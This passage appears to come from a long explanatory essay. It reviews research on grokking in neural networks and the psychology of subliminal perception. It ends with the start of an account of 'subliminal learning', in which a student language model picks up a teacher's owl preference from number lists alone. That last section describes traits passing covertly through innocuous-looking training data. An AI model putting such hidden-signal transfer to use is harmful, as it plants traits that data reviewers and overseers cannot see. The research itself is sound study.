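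Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a grokking network does change suddenly. They start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected rather than knowing many separate facts about it. The highest of their three kinds of understanding is "principled understanding", which a model has when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. Addition by rotation fits this well, because a few frequencies produce all 12,769 answers, including the 70% that the network never trained on.

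In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) sets out conditions for understanding that a machine could meet in principle. The system must have an internal model that captures real regularities in its subject, stable links between the model and the subject, and reliable predictions that come from the model rather than from luck or memory. A regularity counts as real only if describing it takes less than listing all the cases. A lookup table fails this test because it compresses nothing. The modulo 113 network meets the conditions, with the circle as its model and the input weights as the link between each symbol and its place on the circle. Freeborn's notion of understanding is deliberately thin. It comes in degrees, and Freeborn does not offer it as an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by the word.

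The case against rests mainly on how little the network can do with its rule. It can add modulo 113 and nothing else. Someone who understands remainders can switch to modulo 109 at once, whereas Nanda and colleagues had to train a new network, which arrived at a new set of frequencies. Beckmann and Queloz themselves say that understanding lets an agent cope with new circumstances and work out what would happen if things were different. A different modulus is about the simplest change to this task, but the network has no input for the modulus, so it can't be given a different one.

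The network has mastered everything it was shown, and nothing about its symbols shows that they stand for quantities, so there is good reason not to count the missing ability as a failure. But this doesn't justify crediting the network with the ability. We wouldn't normally say that a person who had learned only to turn 113 unlabeled symbols around a circle understood addition.

Freeborn also argues that even where deep learning systems understand something, their understanding usually falls short of the scientific ideal. What they learn doesn't match the natural variables of the subject, and a few general principles seldom unify it. The two-layer networks of He and colleagues are a small example. In an idealized version of these networks, the right answer gets a boost to its score, but the doubles of the two inputs also get boosts half as large. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the candidates 6 (from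 3 + 3) and 3 (from 5 + 5) get extra points that come from the network's method and not from arithmetic. The right answer still scores highest every time, so accuracy is perfect.

On balance, the evidence supports the claim that the network has found a rule and no longer depends on a memorized list of answers. This is a substantial result and meets a minimal definition of understanding, but it falls well short of the complete understanding that "grok" has implied since Heinlein coined the word.

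Networks can also learn to add by rotation without grokking. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 60% or more of the table, the networks learned this rule, but test performance improved along with training performance, without a delay. If having the circuit counts as understanding, these networks understand modular addition as well as the others do, although they did not grok it by the definition of Power and colleagues.

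## What causes the delay: weight decay and other explanations

If some networks learn the circuit without delay, the circuit alone cannot explain why others take thousands of extra steps to generalize. The most common explanation is weight decay, which fits modular addition fairly well. But the best-known run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, and some very simple models grok without forming a circuit.

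### Smaller weights for the same answers

Once a network gives nearly all the probability to the right answer on every training example, the gradient is close to zero, and weight decay becomes the main force moving the weights. Many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and decay gradually moves the network toward the smaller ones. If the weights that generalize are smaller than the weights that memorize, the network will eventually generalize, but only after its weights have shrunk.

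*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains the delay in terms of the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In this account, the training loss is near zero for any norm above a certain value, but the test loss is low only in a "Goldilocks zone" around that value. A network whose norm starts too large fits its training data quickly, while still far from the zone, and weight decay then slowly brings the norm down into it.

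Liu and colleagues tested the idea by producing and removing grokking. Image classifiers don't normally grok, but one did when they trained it on 1,000 handwritten digits instead of 60,000 and made its starting weights larger than usual. On arithmetic, they almost eliminated grokking by holding the weight norm at a small value throughout training.

This doesn't explain why the weights that generalize should be smaller. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the difference to efficiency, which is how large a score a circuit can give the right answer for a given weight norm. Larger scores keep lowering the training loss even after every answer is right, but they require larger weights, which decay keeps shrinking. The balance between these effects leaves more weight in the more efficient circuit. A memorizing circuit must store more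 for nearly every new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, whereas a circuit that carries out the general rule can stay the same. Above some critical training set size, the general circuit is therefore more efficient.

For a delay to occur, the general circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation where two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits and training changed only how strongly each one contributed. The test loss fell late when the general table was more efficient but its contribution grew more slowly. It fell immediately when both contributions could grow equally fast, and it never fell when the general table was less efficient.

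The theory also predicted, before anyone had reported it, that a network that has grokked should stop generalizing if it continues training on a much smaller part of the same table, because memorization becomes the more efficient solution again. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table modulo 113 until the networks made no errors, then continued training them on subsets of it. Test accuracy fell to nearly zero when the subset was below a critical size, which was about the same at every decay strength they tried. They call this loss of generalization "ungrokking".

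Ungrokking is evidence against thinking of grokking as an insight. The network loses its ability to generalize when it is trained on fewer examples than before, even though none of them are false or conflicting. A person who understood addition wouldn't forget it just because they were practicing on a shorter list of sums.

Near the critical dataset size, a few networks settled at an intermediate test accuracy, 83% in one case. Varma and colleagues count at least six clear cases in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples (12–16% of the table). Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

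One result from Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with this theory. Their networks never generalized on the modulo 53 task at decay strength 1, but they did at strength 5. Nanda and colleagues suspect that such a small table is so easy to memorize that only stronger decay favors the general solution. According to Varma and colleagues, however, decay strength should affect only how long grokking takes, not which circuit the network ends up using. Both groups could be right if the runs at strength 1 were too short.

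### How long the delay should last

The weight-decay account also gives an estimate of the delay. If the gradient is exactly zero, each step multiplies every weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay strength. Let V be the sum of the squared weights. Squaring the factor roughly doubles the rate of shrinkage, so after t steps

V ≈ V at memorization × e^(−2 × learning rate × decay strength × t)

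If the network generalizes when V has fallen to the value typical of a network that has grokked, solving for t gives

delay ≈ ln(V at memorization / V after grokking) / (2 × learning rate × decay strength)

For example, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, V falls tenfold in about 1,150 steps. Liu and colleagues derived the same relationship for the norm instead of its square, so their version has no factor of 2.

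In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured the delay at eight weight decay strengths. They trained one-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97, at a learning rate of 0.001, with ten runs per setting. The measured delays below are calculated from the paper's averages and exclude the steps spent on memorizing.

| Decay strength | Runs that grokked | Steps to 99% test accuracy | ln(V ratio) | Delay from formula | Measured delay |
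|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 1.94 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 2.37 | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2.40 | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2.28 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 | about 0 | about 0 | – |

Between 0.1 and 1, the formula's prediction is within about 20% of the measured delay, which is impressive for a calculation that leaves out the gradient.

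Truong and colleagues write the rate without the factor of 2. This doesn't contradict their proofs, which determine the delay only up to a constant factor, but it affects how they interpret one measurement. At decay strength 1, V shrank by about 0.14% per step. They compare this with 0.1% and conclude that AdamW amplifies the effect of weight decay. But pure decay would shrink V by 0.2% per step, so V shrank more slowly than that, as one would expect if the gradient was still pushing some of the weights back up.

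The failures at the two ends of the table probably have different causes. At a weight decay of 0.01, Truong and colleagues conclude that decay is too weak to cause grokking, but they stopped these runs after 15,000 steps, and the networks may well have grokked with more training. With a ln(V ratio) of about 2, the formula gives a delay of roughly 100,000 steps. By the end of the runs, V had fallen from 14,686 to 11,877, close to the roughly 10,900 that decay alone would give.

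At a decay strength of 2, decay is so strong that the network never reaches the large weights typical of memorization. V was about 600 both at memorization and at the end, so the formula gives no delay, yet the three runs that grokked needed more than 40,000 steps. Some of those steps may have gone into memorizing, but the formula doesn't work here either way. At a decay strength of 5, no network grokked.

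The formula also fits poorly in two other experiments in the same paper. The delay should be inversely proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should make it ten times as long. Instead, the average number of steps to grokking increased 57-fold, from 1,760 to about 100,000. In the other experiment, the delay was 3.5 times as long for multiplication modulo 97 as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger fall in V, but the logarithm of the ratio was only about a fifth larger (3.2 compared with 2.6), so most of the difference must come from something else.

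Even so, the formula is somewhat useful for prediction, unlike the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues. Truong and colleagues used their formula to build a procedure that estimates the delay from measurements taken at the moment of memorization, with an average error of about 35%.

### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' division network generalized with plain Adam and no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' addition network did not grok when they removed weight decay. Its excluded loss didn't rise either, which suggests that the circuit never began to form.

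The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. The division network had two layers instead of one and trained on half of its table instead of 30%. It also trained for a million steps, while Nanda and colleagues' main run lasted 40,000, by which point the division network hadn't begun to generalize either. So Nanda and colleagues' result shows that their network needed something like weight decay to grok in a reasonable time, but not that grokking is impossible without it.

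Other experiments by Nanda and colleagues suggest that networks can grok without weight decay. When they replaced it with dropout, all three networks grokked at each of two settings. When they used an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, none did. This is surprising if grokking only requires smaller weights, because an L1 penalty shrinks them too. They speculate that dropout and weight decay both spread a calculation over many neurons, as addition by rotation requires, while an L1 penalty concentrates it in a few.

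Power and colleagues had already tried a version of weight decay that pulls each weight toward its starting value instead of toward zero. It also helped networks generalize from less data, though not quite as much as ordinary weight decay. They concluded that a preference for weights near zero explains only part of weight decay's benefit.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can happen without weight decay, but they don't think it is wrong. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. This would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay gets weaker but can still happen without it. Liu and colleagues also need some implicit influence of this kind. In their toy model, a network with large starting weights and no weight decay never generalized. But in their experiment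 on predicting a property of molecules, a network with no weight decay and starting weights three times the usual size showed a sharp late drop in test loss.

Both groups are adding an assumption to save the theory. This is reasonable, but it explains little until someone identifies what takes the place of weight decay when it is absent.

### Slingshots and rounding errors

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, examined Adam's role in the delay. They repeated the division experiment without weight decay and found the same late rise in validation accuracy, after about 100,000 steps. They also tracked the norm of the last layer's weights, which went through a repeating cycle. It grew rapidly, then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong again, and the norm leveled off. They call each cycle a "slingshot". The activations feeding into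 the last layer hardly changed while the norm was growing, but changed quickly at the spike. In runs without explicit regularization, grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of a slingshot.

Adam's rescaling makes such instability possible. Late in training the gradients are tiny, but Adam divides them by their typical size, which brings the steps back to nearly full size. Adam also adds a small constant, epsilon, to the divisor. With a steady gradient of 0.0000001, the step is 91% of its full size if epsilon is 10⁻⁸, but only 1% if epsilon is 10⁻⁵. When Thilak and colleagues set epsilon to 10⁻⁵, the network had no slingshots and still hadn't generalized after 500,000 steps. Smaller values gave more slingshots and earlier grokking.

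This is suggestive, but besides preventing slingshots, a larger epsilon makes every late step much smaller, so the network may have failed to generalize because its weights hardly moved. Nanda and colleagues also found that many of their one-layer networks grokked without slingshots when weight decay was on, so slingshots aren't necessary in general. They think slingshots may substitute for regularization when there is none.

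If so, this could help explain the conflict over weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw strong slingshots in their two-layer networks but not in many of their one-layer ones, and the division network had two layers. They also produced slingshots in a one-layer network by calculating the loss with less numerical precision, which rounds many small gradients to zero.

Another explanation is rounding error. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that without regularization, it often prevents networks from grokking. After memorization the scores keep growing, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. If a wrong answer is 20 points behind the right one, its term in the probability formula is about two billionths of the right answer's, and adding it to the right answer's term in 32-bit arithmetic leaves that term unchanged. The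 right answer then has a computed probability of exactly 1, and training on that example no longer raises its score.

Prieto and colleagues call this "Softmax Collapse", after the softmax formula that turns scores into probabilities. When they replaced softmax with a version that avoids the problem, networks grokked without regularization. A separate change to the training algorithm made the networks generalize quickly.

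Weight decay has a more modest role in this explanation. It would help partly by keeping the scores from growing until the calculation fails, and not only because the general solution has smaller weights. It is less clear whether collapse stopped Nanda and colleagues' network. But the experiments show that a network that fails to grok without decay may be failing because of numerical errors, so such failures are weak evidence that decay is necessary.

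### From fixed to learned features

Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2024 that grokking happens when a network first fits its training data with roughly the features it started with and only later learns better ones. Features are the quantities a network calculates from an input before combining them into an answer. In a fixed-feature model, these never change, and training only adjusts how much each one counts. A neural network can behave almost like this early in training, because a small change to every weight may be enough to fit the data. This explanation doesn't require weight decay, but something must keep the features changing after the network has fitted the training data.

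Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, work out a version of the idea in which weight decay is what keeps the features changing. They study networks trained with squared error and an L2 penalty. The penalty stops the network from fitting its targets exactly, and it leaves the largest errors where the current features are weakest. For a network with one hidden layer, the share of a pattern in the targets that remains unlearned is

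2 × decay strength / (feature strength + 2 × decay strength)

Feature strength here measures how easily training can change the output along that pattern. If it is 198 times the decay strength, 1% of the pattern remains as error. If it is only twice the decay strength, half remains. These errors keep producing gradients, which strengthen the features that the task needs, and the stronger features eventually change the answers on unseen examples.

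Here weight decay keeps the network learning by preventing it from settling completely on its first fit, whereas in the account of Varma and colleagues it clears away a finished memorizing solution. The predicted delay is again inversely proportional to the learning rate times the decay strength. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this on modular addition with an 84-by-90 grid of the two settings, and found the same scaling in a transformer.

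*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, October 2026) proved that grokking can occur without weight decay, though in a much simpler model. Each input is a list of numbers. One of them, the "core" number, reveals the correct label (+1 or −1) but is very small, and the rest are random noise. In any limited set of examples, some of the noise happens to correlate with the labels, so the model can quickly get most of its training examples right by using it. The weight on the core number is the product of two parameters, each of which speeds up the other's growth, so it grows slowly at first and faster later. The smaller the core number, the longer this takes. With 400 training examples, 395 noise features and no weight decay, the model reached 95% test accuracy long after it had fitted the training set.

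In this model, weight decay can even prevent grokking. The contribution of the core number, which should ideally reach 1, ends up at

1 − decay strength / (signal × q)

or at zero if this is negative. The signal is the scale of the core number, and q is roughly the share of the labels' variation that the noise cannot account for. With a signal of 0.01 and 360 noise features for the 400 examples, q is about 0.1. A decay strength of just 0.001 then removes the core number's contribution entirely, and the model never groks, although it does with weaker decay or none.

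This proof shows that weight decay isn't necessary for grokking in general. But it explains little about modular addition, where the network has to construct the useful features because the input doesn't contain one ready-made. Gning and Dohmatob deliberately left out feature construction so that they could calculate everything else.

### Grokking in linear models

Grokking doesn't require a neural network. It can happen in a model with two weights, whose output is the first weight times one input plus the second weight times another. The target is always equal to the first input, which is 1 in every example. The second input is 0 in every training example and 1 in the test example. The first weight starts at 0 and the second at 5. The learning rate is 0.1, the decay strength is 0.01, and the loss is half the squared error. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.5 of the target.

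| Step | Output on training examples | Output on test example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 2.83 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 1.67 |
| 2,500 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Training accuracy reaches 100% at step 7. Test accuracy stays at zero until just before step 2,300, then jumps to 100%. This is the grokking curve, including the sudden rise, but the only change during the delay is that the second weight shrinks by 0.1% per step. That weight has no effect on the training examples, so the gradient never changes it and only weight decay can reduce it. Without decay, it would stay at 5.

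The example is artificial because the test input differs from all the training inputs. But even when training and test examples come from the same source, a linear model with more weights than training examples has some combinations of weights that don't affect its training answers. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) solves this case exactly for models with fixed features. Part of the weights' movement changes predictions on unseen examples but not on training examples, and weight decay alone determines how fast this part shrinks. In one test, Kim rescaled this part without changing any training prediction, and the delay changed by the logarithmic amount that the theory gives.

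Decay helps here only because the right value for the second input's weight is zero. If the true answer depended on that input, decay would pull the weight away from the right value or past it. Similarly, weight decay can lead to generalization in a network only if the weights that generalize are among the small ones.

Kim also found that the delay in modular addition scales with the learning rate and decay strength almost exactly as in the linear theory. This scaling alone doesn't show that grokking in neural networks is the same process. Pracher and colleagues point out that a delay inversely proportional to learning rate times decay strength is compatible with both fixed and changing features. They also list earlier reports of grokking in linear estimators, logistic models and Gaussian processes. Kim writes that the linear theory does not cover grokking without weight decay, the learning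 of new features, or the abrupt jump in accuracy.

### Modular addition and grokking in general

Weight decay is a well-supported explanation for delayed generalization in modular addition. At moderate strengths it makes grokking faster and more reliable, and the length of the delay is roughly consistent with the time the weights need to shrink. There is also strong evidence that the networks build a general circuit during the delay. How decay helps is less clear. It might favor the more efficient circuit, keep the scores small enough for accurate arithmetic, or leave errors that drive further learning, and all three could happen in the same network. Whether decay is strictly necessary for this task probably depends on the network's depth, the optimizer, the numerical precision and the length of training.

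Grokking in general doesn't require weight decay, slingshots, new features or a circuit. For each of these, there is at least one example of grokking without it. In all of these examples, one process fits the training data quickly while a slower one improves the answers on unseen data. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) gives a sufficient condition of this kind for a broad class of networks trained with weight decay. The slow process may construct an algorithm, or it may gradually shrink a number that should have been zero from the start.

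The curve alone is therefore not evidence of insight. The model with two weights learns everything it will ever learn about the task in the first 50 steps, so nobody would say it comes to understand anything at step 2,300.

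## What "subliminal" means in psychology

"Subliminal" means "below the threshold", from the Latin *limen*. The word comes from an experimental science, so psychologists have procedures for deciding when it applies. In *Subliminal Projection* (1957), the advertising executive Weir quoted a psychology dictionary that applied the word to stimuli "not sufficiently intense to arouse definite sensations" but that still affect how a person responds.

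This definition has four parts. A perceiver is aware of some things and not of others. The perceiver has a threshold of awareness. The stimulus falls below that threshold, but the perceiver would recognize it if it lasted longer or were louder. The stimulus still affects the perceiver.

Each part of the definition rules something out. Carbon monoxide can make people drowsy without their noticing, but it isn't a subliminal stimulus, because it has no smell at any concentration. A sound too faint to hear isn't subliminal if it affects nobody. Being unaware of a stimulus's influence isn't enough either. Dienes and Seth, in *Consciousness*, describe an experiment in which people first said whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Those digits then influenced their estimates of the most they would pay. The participants knew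 the number and were unaware only of its effect on them.

### Two thresholds of awareness

To keep a word below the threshold, experimenters usually mask it. They show it briefly and then replace it with a pattern, such as a string of letters, which interrupts processing of the word. The shorter the time between the start of the word and the start of the mask, the less people see. The critical time can be 15 milliseconds for one person and 200 for another, so a single setting won't hide the word from everyone.

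In the 1980s, Cheesman and Merikle distinguished the subjective threshold, at which people believe they are only guessing, from the objective threshold, at which they do no better than guessing. Measuring the objective threshold requires a forced-choice test, in which participants must answer every time, even if they think they saw nothing.

Cheesman and Merikle flashed one of four color words, so guessing would give 25% correct answers. Dienes and Seth report that participants at the subjective threshold were right 66% of the time. Accuracy fell to 25% only when the words were masked even sooner, at the objective threshold. Cheesman and Merikle then had people name a color while a color word flashed, which people normally do more slowly when the word and the color disagree. This slowing occurred with words below the subjective threshold but not with words below the objective threshold.

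Whether the 66% score counts as subliminal perception depends on the choice of threshold. *New methods, old questions* explains that researchers who prefer the objective threshold treat any score above chance as a sign of awareness, while those who prefer the subjective threshold treat the same score as evidence of unconscious perception, provided the participants report no awareness.

Dienes and Seth mostly defend the subjective threshold. According to several theories of consciousness, people see something consciously only if they know they are seeing it. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can correctly guess whether a shape is an X or an O while insisting they see nothing, and it would be odd to call that conscious sight.

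An experiment by Merikle and Joordens suggests that the subjective threshold marks a real difference. They flashed "red" or "green" and then showed a row of colored symbols, whose color disagreed with the word three times out of four. People who saw the word could use this pattern to expect the other color, and they responded faster when word and color disagreed. When the word was below the subjective threshold, people responded faster when the two agreed, so the word affected them but they could not use it to predict the color.

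### Popcorn, Coca-Cola and self-help tapes

The word "subliminal" became famous mostly because of James Vicary, a market researcher who gave a press conference on September 12, 1957. *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* (Messaris, 2013) recounts his claim that he had flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" on the screen during a film at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, for 1/3,000 of a second at five-second intervals. Vicary said that over six weeks and 45,699 customers, sales of Coca-Cola rose by 18.1% and popcorn by 57.5%.

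The Nation called subliminal advertising the most alarming discovery since the Gatling gun, and a senator warned that teetotalers might find themselves wanting beer. But Vicary never published the study. In 1962 he admitted to the magazine Advertising Age that he had too little data for the results to mean anything, according to *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* (Ornes, 2008). Dienes and Seth think the study was probably a hoax. Even if the sales figures were real, the film or the weather could have caused a rise at one cinema.

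Messaris doubts that American audiences have encountered truly subliminal advertising since. A single frame of ordinary film lasts 1/24 of a second, which may be too short for people to read a message but is long enough for them to notice that something flashed. The United Kingdom nevertheless bans subliminal messages in advertising.

A better experiment gives the idea some support. In 2006, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus flashed either "Lipton Ice" or a scrambled version of the name for 23 milliseconds, with a row of Xs before and after it, then offered people a choice of drinks. Among thirsty participants, more than 80% of those shown the name chose Lipton Ice, compared with 20% of those shown the scrambled version. The effect is large, but it was found in a laboratory among people who already wanted a drink. The check on awareness was also fairly weak. Nobody in a separate group could say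 what had flashed, but asking them to choose between two possible names would have been a more sensitive test.

Self-help tapes were a bigger business. Americans spent $50 million on subliminal tapes in 1987, according to an estimate cited in a National Academies chapter. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991) gave such tapes to 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem. Some of the memory tapes carried self-esteem labels, and vice versa. After a month of use, neither kind of tape had produced its claimed effect. Memory and self-esteem both improved somewhat in all the groups, which Greenwald and colleagues attributed to a placebo effect. More than a third of the participants believed they had improved specifically in what the label promised.

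People felt the promised improvement even when the labels were swapped and the tape was for something else. The defenders' reply in Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results, study says*, that most users feel the tapes work, is therefore a poor argument.

### What laboratories have found

Greenwald accepted that subliminal effects could occur and went on to study priming, in which one stimulus, the prime, changes how people respond to a later one, the target. University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996) reports that his group could reliably produce subliminal priming if the target followed the prime within a tenth of a second and participants had to answer quickly. This effect is much briefer than one that would make people go and buy popcorn. Greenwald considered unconscious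 cognition "a pretty dumb but fast processor".

Brief exposure can also change what people like. In 1980, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed unfamiliar shapes and found that people later preferred those shapes to new ones, although they couldn't tell which ones they had seen. Dienes and Seth note that later results are mixed on whether the effect is larger with or without awareness.

In *Prevailing theories of consciousness are challenged by novel cross-modal associations*, Scott, Samaha and colleagues tested whether people can learn a new connection between two things they don't consciously perceive. In their first experiment, they lowered the volume for each participant until they could no longer make out words. They then quietly played two pairs, such as "Mike, pianist" and "Paul, accountant", twice each into the participant's right ear, while the participant pressed keys in response to clearly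 audible numbers in the left. Immediately afterwards, the participant heard one of the names and one of the professions at normal volume and classified the profession as creative or not.

People were about 14 milliseconds slower if the name had gone with that profession in the quiet recording, although a connection might be expected to make them faster. Scott and colleagues suggest that the name starts the associated response too early, so people suppress it while they wait for the profession and then need extra time to give that same response. They proposed this explanation after the first result, but they designed the next experiment to produce the same slowing, and it did.

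Three more experiments used hidden written words, a mixture of speech and writing, and tones with rows of symbols, respectively. The Bayes factor in the table is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect of roughly the expected size than if there is no effect. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for an effect, a value below 1/3 is substantial evidence against one, and anything in between is indecisive.

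| Hidden pair | Participants analyzed | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken name and spoken profession | 58 | 6.89 |
| Written name and written profession | 55 | 5.86 |
| Spoken name and written profession | 60 | 6.27 |
| Tones and row of symbols | 52 | 2.05 |

The evidence is moderate for the word pairs and weak for the tones and symbols. When Scott and colleagues also excluded every trial on which someone believed they had perceived any word, the figure for written pairs dropped to 2.47. The experiments also provide little evidence of how long such associations last, because participants were always tested straight after the exposure.

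Another line of research concerns perceptual learning, the improvement in seeing or hearing that comes with practice. In *Perceptual learning without perception*, Watanabe, Náñez and Sasaki (2001) had people do a demanding task in the center of a screen while dots moved in the background. Kim, Ling and colleagues (2015) explain in *Dual mechanisms governing reward-driven perceptual learning* that only 5% of the dots moved in a common direction and the rest moved at random, so participants could do no better than guess the direction, before or after training. Yet they became better at identifying that same direction when 10% of the dots moved together, enough for people to see it.

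Watanabe and colleagues concluded that frequent exposure alone is enough for such learning. A follow-up, *Is subliminal learning really passive?* (Seitz and Watanabe, 2003), used the phrase long before AI researchers applied it to language models, which some critics think it doesn't fit. The study showed participants four directions of motion equally often while they picked out two white letters from a series of mostly black ones. One direction always accompanied the white letters, and participants improved only on that direction.

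Seitz and Watanabe suggest that recognizing a target triggers an internal reward, which strengthens whatever the visual system is processing at that moment. The main experiment had only five participants, but later work supports the idea. In 2009, Seitz, Kim and Watanabe gave drops of water to people who had gone without food and drink, timing the drops to coincide with images they couldn't see. To hide an image, the researchers showed it to one eye and rapidly changing colored patterns to the other. The participants had no task, but they still became better at perceiving the images that came with water.

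### How to show that someone was unaware

*Predictions from masked motion with and without obstacles* explains that claims of subliminal influence combine two tests, one of whether the stimulus had an effect and one of whether people were aware of it. Showing that people were unaware is much harder than showing an effect, because a test that is too short can miss awareness.

Suppose someone sees just enough to choose correctly between two words 60% of the time. In a test of 20 trials, this person has about a 24% chance of scoring 10 or lower, which would look like pure guessing. With 200 trials, the chance of scoring 100 or lower is well under 1%. In *Do Subliminal Stimuli Enter the Mind Unnoticed?*, Greenwald and Draine report that critics had called the existing tests "intrinsically inconclusive", and they offer a new method in response.

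It is still hard to show that participants were unaware of a stimulus. *Subliminal Semantic Processing of Grasping Actions* (2026) reports that 30 participants identified hidden words with 50.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and concludes that they had no awareness of the words. But the Bayes factor was 1.01, so the result supports neither awareness nor its absence. Accuracy that close to 50% does suggest that any awareness was slight.

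Subjective reports have a different weakness. Someone who says "I'm guessing" may have a faint impression that they don't trust. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* points out that modern perception research has largely replaced the idea of a fixed sensory threshold with signal detection theory. On that theory, sensory evidence varies continuously, and people choose how much of it they need before they say they saw something. A cautious person will therefore more often deny seeing a stimulus than a bold person with the same eyesight will.

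Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, measured confidence in a way designed to remove this bias and found no unconscious perception of masked images. When people did better than chance, they probably had some conscious experience. Most of the experts in the field whom Peters and Lau surveyed acknowledged that convincing evidence was lacking but believed in unconscious perception anyway.

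*Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge* seems to support Peters and Lau. But it defines the objective threshold as 75% correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, as *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* explains. Agreement at that level shows that the two measures rise together, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when people perform at chance.

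Researchers can respond by defining "guess" strictly for participants or having them bet money on their answers. They can also point out, as *Strongly masked content retained in memory made accessible through repetition* does, that forced-choice tests may pick up unconscious influences, so a score above chance doesn't prove awareness.

Jacoby and colleagues tested for unconscious perception without requiring that people be completely unaware of the word. They flashed a word such as "patch" for 50 milliseconds between two clearly visible words, then asked people to complete PAT__ with any word except one they had just seen. Anyone who consciously saw "patch" would avoid it. People completed such stems with the experiment's words 36% of the time without the flash and 50% of the time with it, an increase that is hard to explain if they always knew what they had seen. When people were told instead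 to use the flashed word if they could, they did so 63% of the time. The researchers took the difference of 13 percentage points between the two instructions as the share of trials with conscious perception.

A few effects also persist at the objective threshold. Naccache and colleagues recorded from electrodes in patients' brains and found that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded differently to threatening and neutral words, although the patients could not tell the two kinds apart. The background-motion experiments also found effects at this threshold, so Peters and Lau's objection applies less strongly to them than to the hidden name pairs, for which Scott and colleagues used the subjective threshold. They chose it because the theory they were testing treats a stimulus as conscious only if people can report it.

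There is good evidence that stimuli can affect people who report no awareness of them, but weaker evidence that those people were completely unaware. The effects are mostly small.

### The scientific sense and the popular sense

In the scientific sense, calling a stimulus subliminal implies that someone with conscious experiences perceives it, but that it is too weak or too brief to become part of those experiences. Calling it subliminal also implies that the person could recognize its content under better conditions. That content usually explains the effect. For example, the hidden word "patch" makes people think of "patch", and hidden motion in one direction improves their perception of that direction.

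A stimulus can be subliminal without anyone having sent it deliberately. A feature from Fairleigh Dickinson University argues that someone must have made the stimulus and hidden it on purpose, because only its creator can know that it is present. But a stimulus can be below the threshold without anyone knowing that it is. For example, a distant conversation might affect a passer-by subliminally even though the speakers never meant anyone to overhear them.

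In the popular sense, a subliminal message is one that somebody has hidden in order to control people's behavior, and its victims can't resist because they don't know what is happening. Whether the message falls below the threshold of conscious perception matters much less. Messaris describes how the word spread to almost any hidden or merely subtle meaning in the media, such as the letters S-E-X that one writer traced in the ice cubes of a gin advertisement. Kachelski and co-authors (1999), who take laboratory research on subliminal stimuli seriously, conclude that neither such hidden words nor backward messages in recorded music work.

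The idea that hidden commands are especially powerful also has little support. Armstrong and Dienes flashed instructions such as "pick cat" or "not cat" below the subjective threshold and asked people to try to follow them by choosing between two visible words. People chose the named word 60% of the time after "pick" and 45% after "not". When they could see the instruction, they followed it almost every time.

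## What carries a trait through unrelated data

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers that have no obvious connection with owls. In psychologists' experiments, by contrast, the hidden words are obviously connected with their effects. The paper's title began with "Subliminal Learning", but the version that Nature published in April 2026 dropped those words from its title and kept "hidden signals in data".

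### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues made a teacher by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt saying that it loved owls. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers and kept only numerical output. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, repeated the procedure with smaller models and printed some of the exchanges. In one, they gave the teacher the numbers 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483 and asked for at most ten more. The teacher, a small Gemma model with a prompt about loving owls, replied with the same five numbers twice, each time in a new order.

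The student started as the same model without the prompt. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned it on the teacher's lists and then asked about its favorites. According to Nature Asia, it named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time. The main control, a student trained on output from a teacher with no favorite, gave those answers 12% of the time. Training on numbers therefore doesn't by itself produce the preference. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

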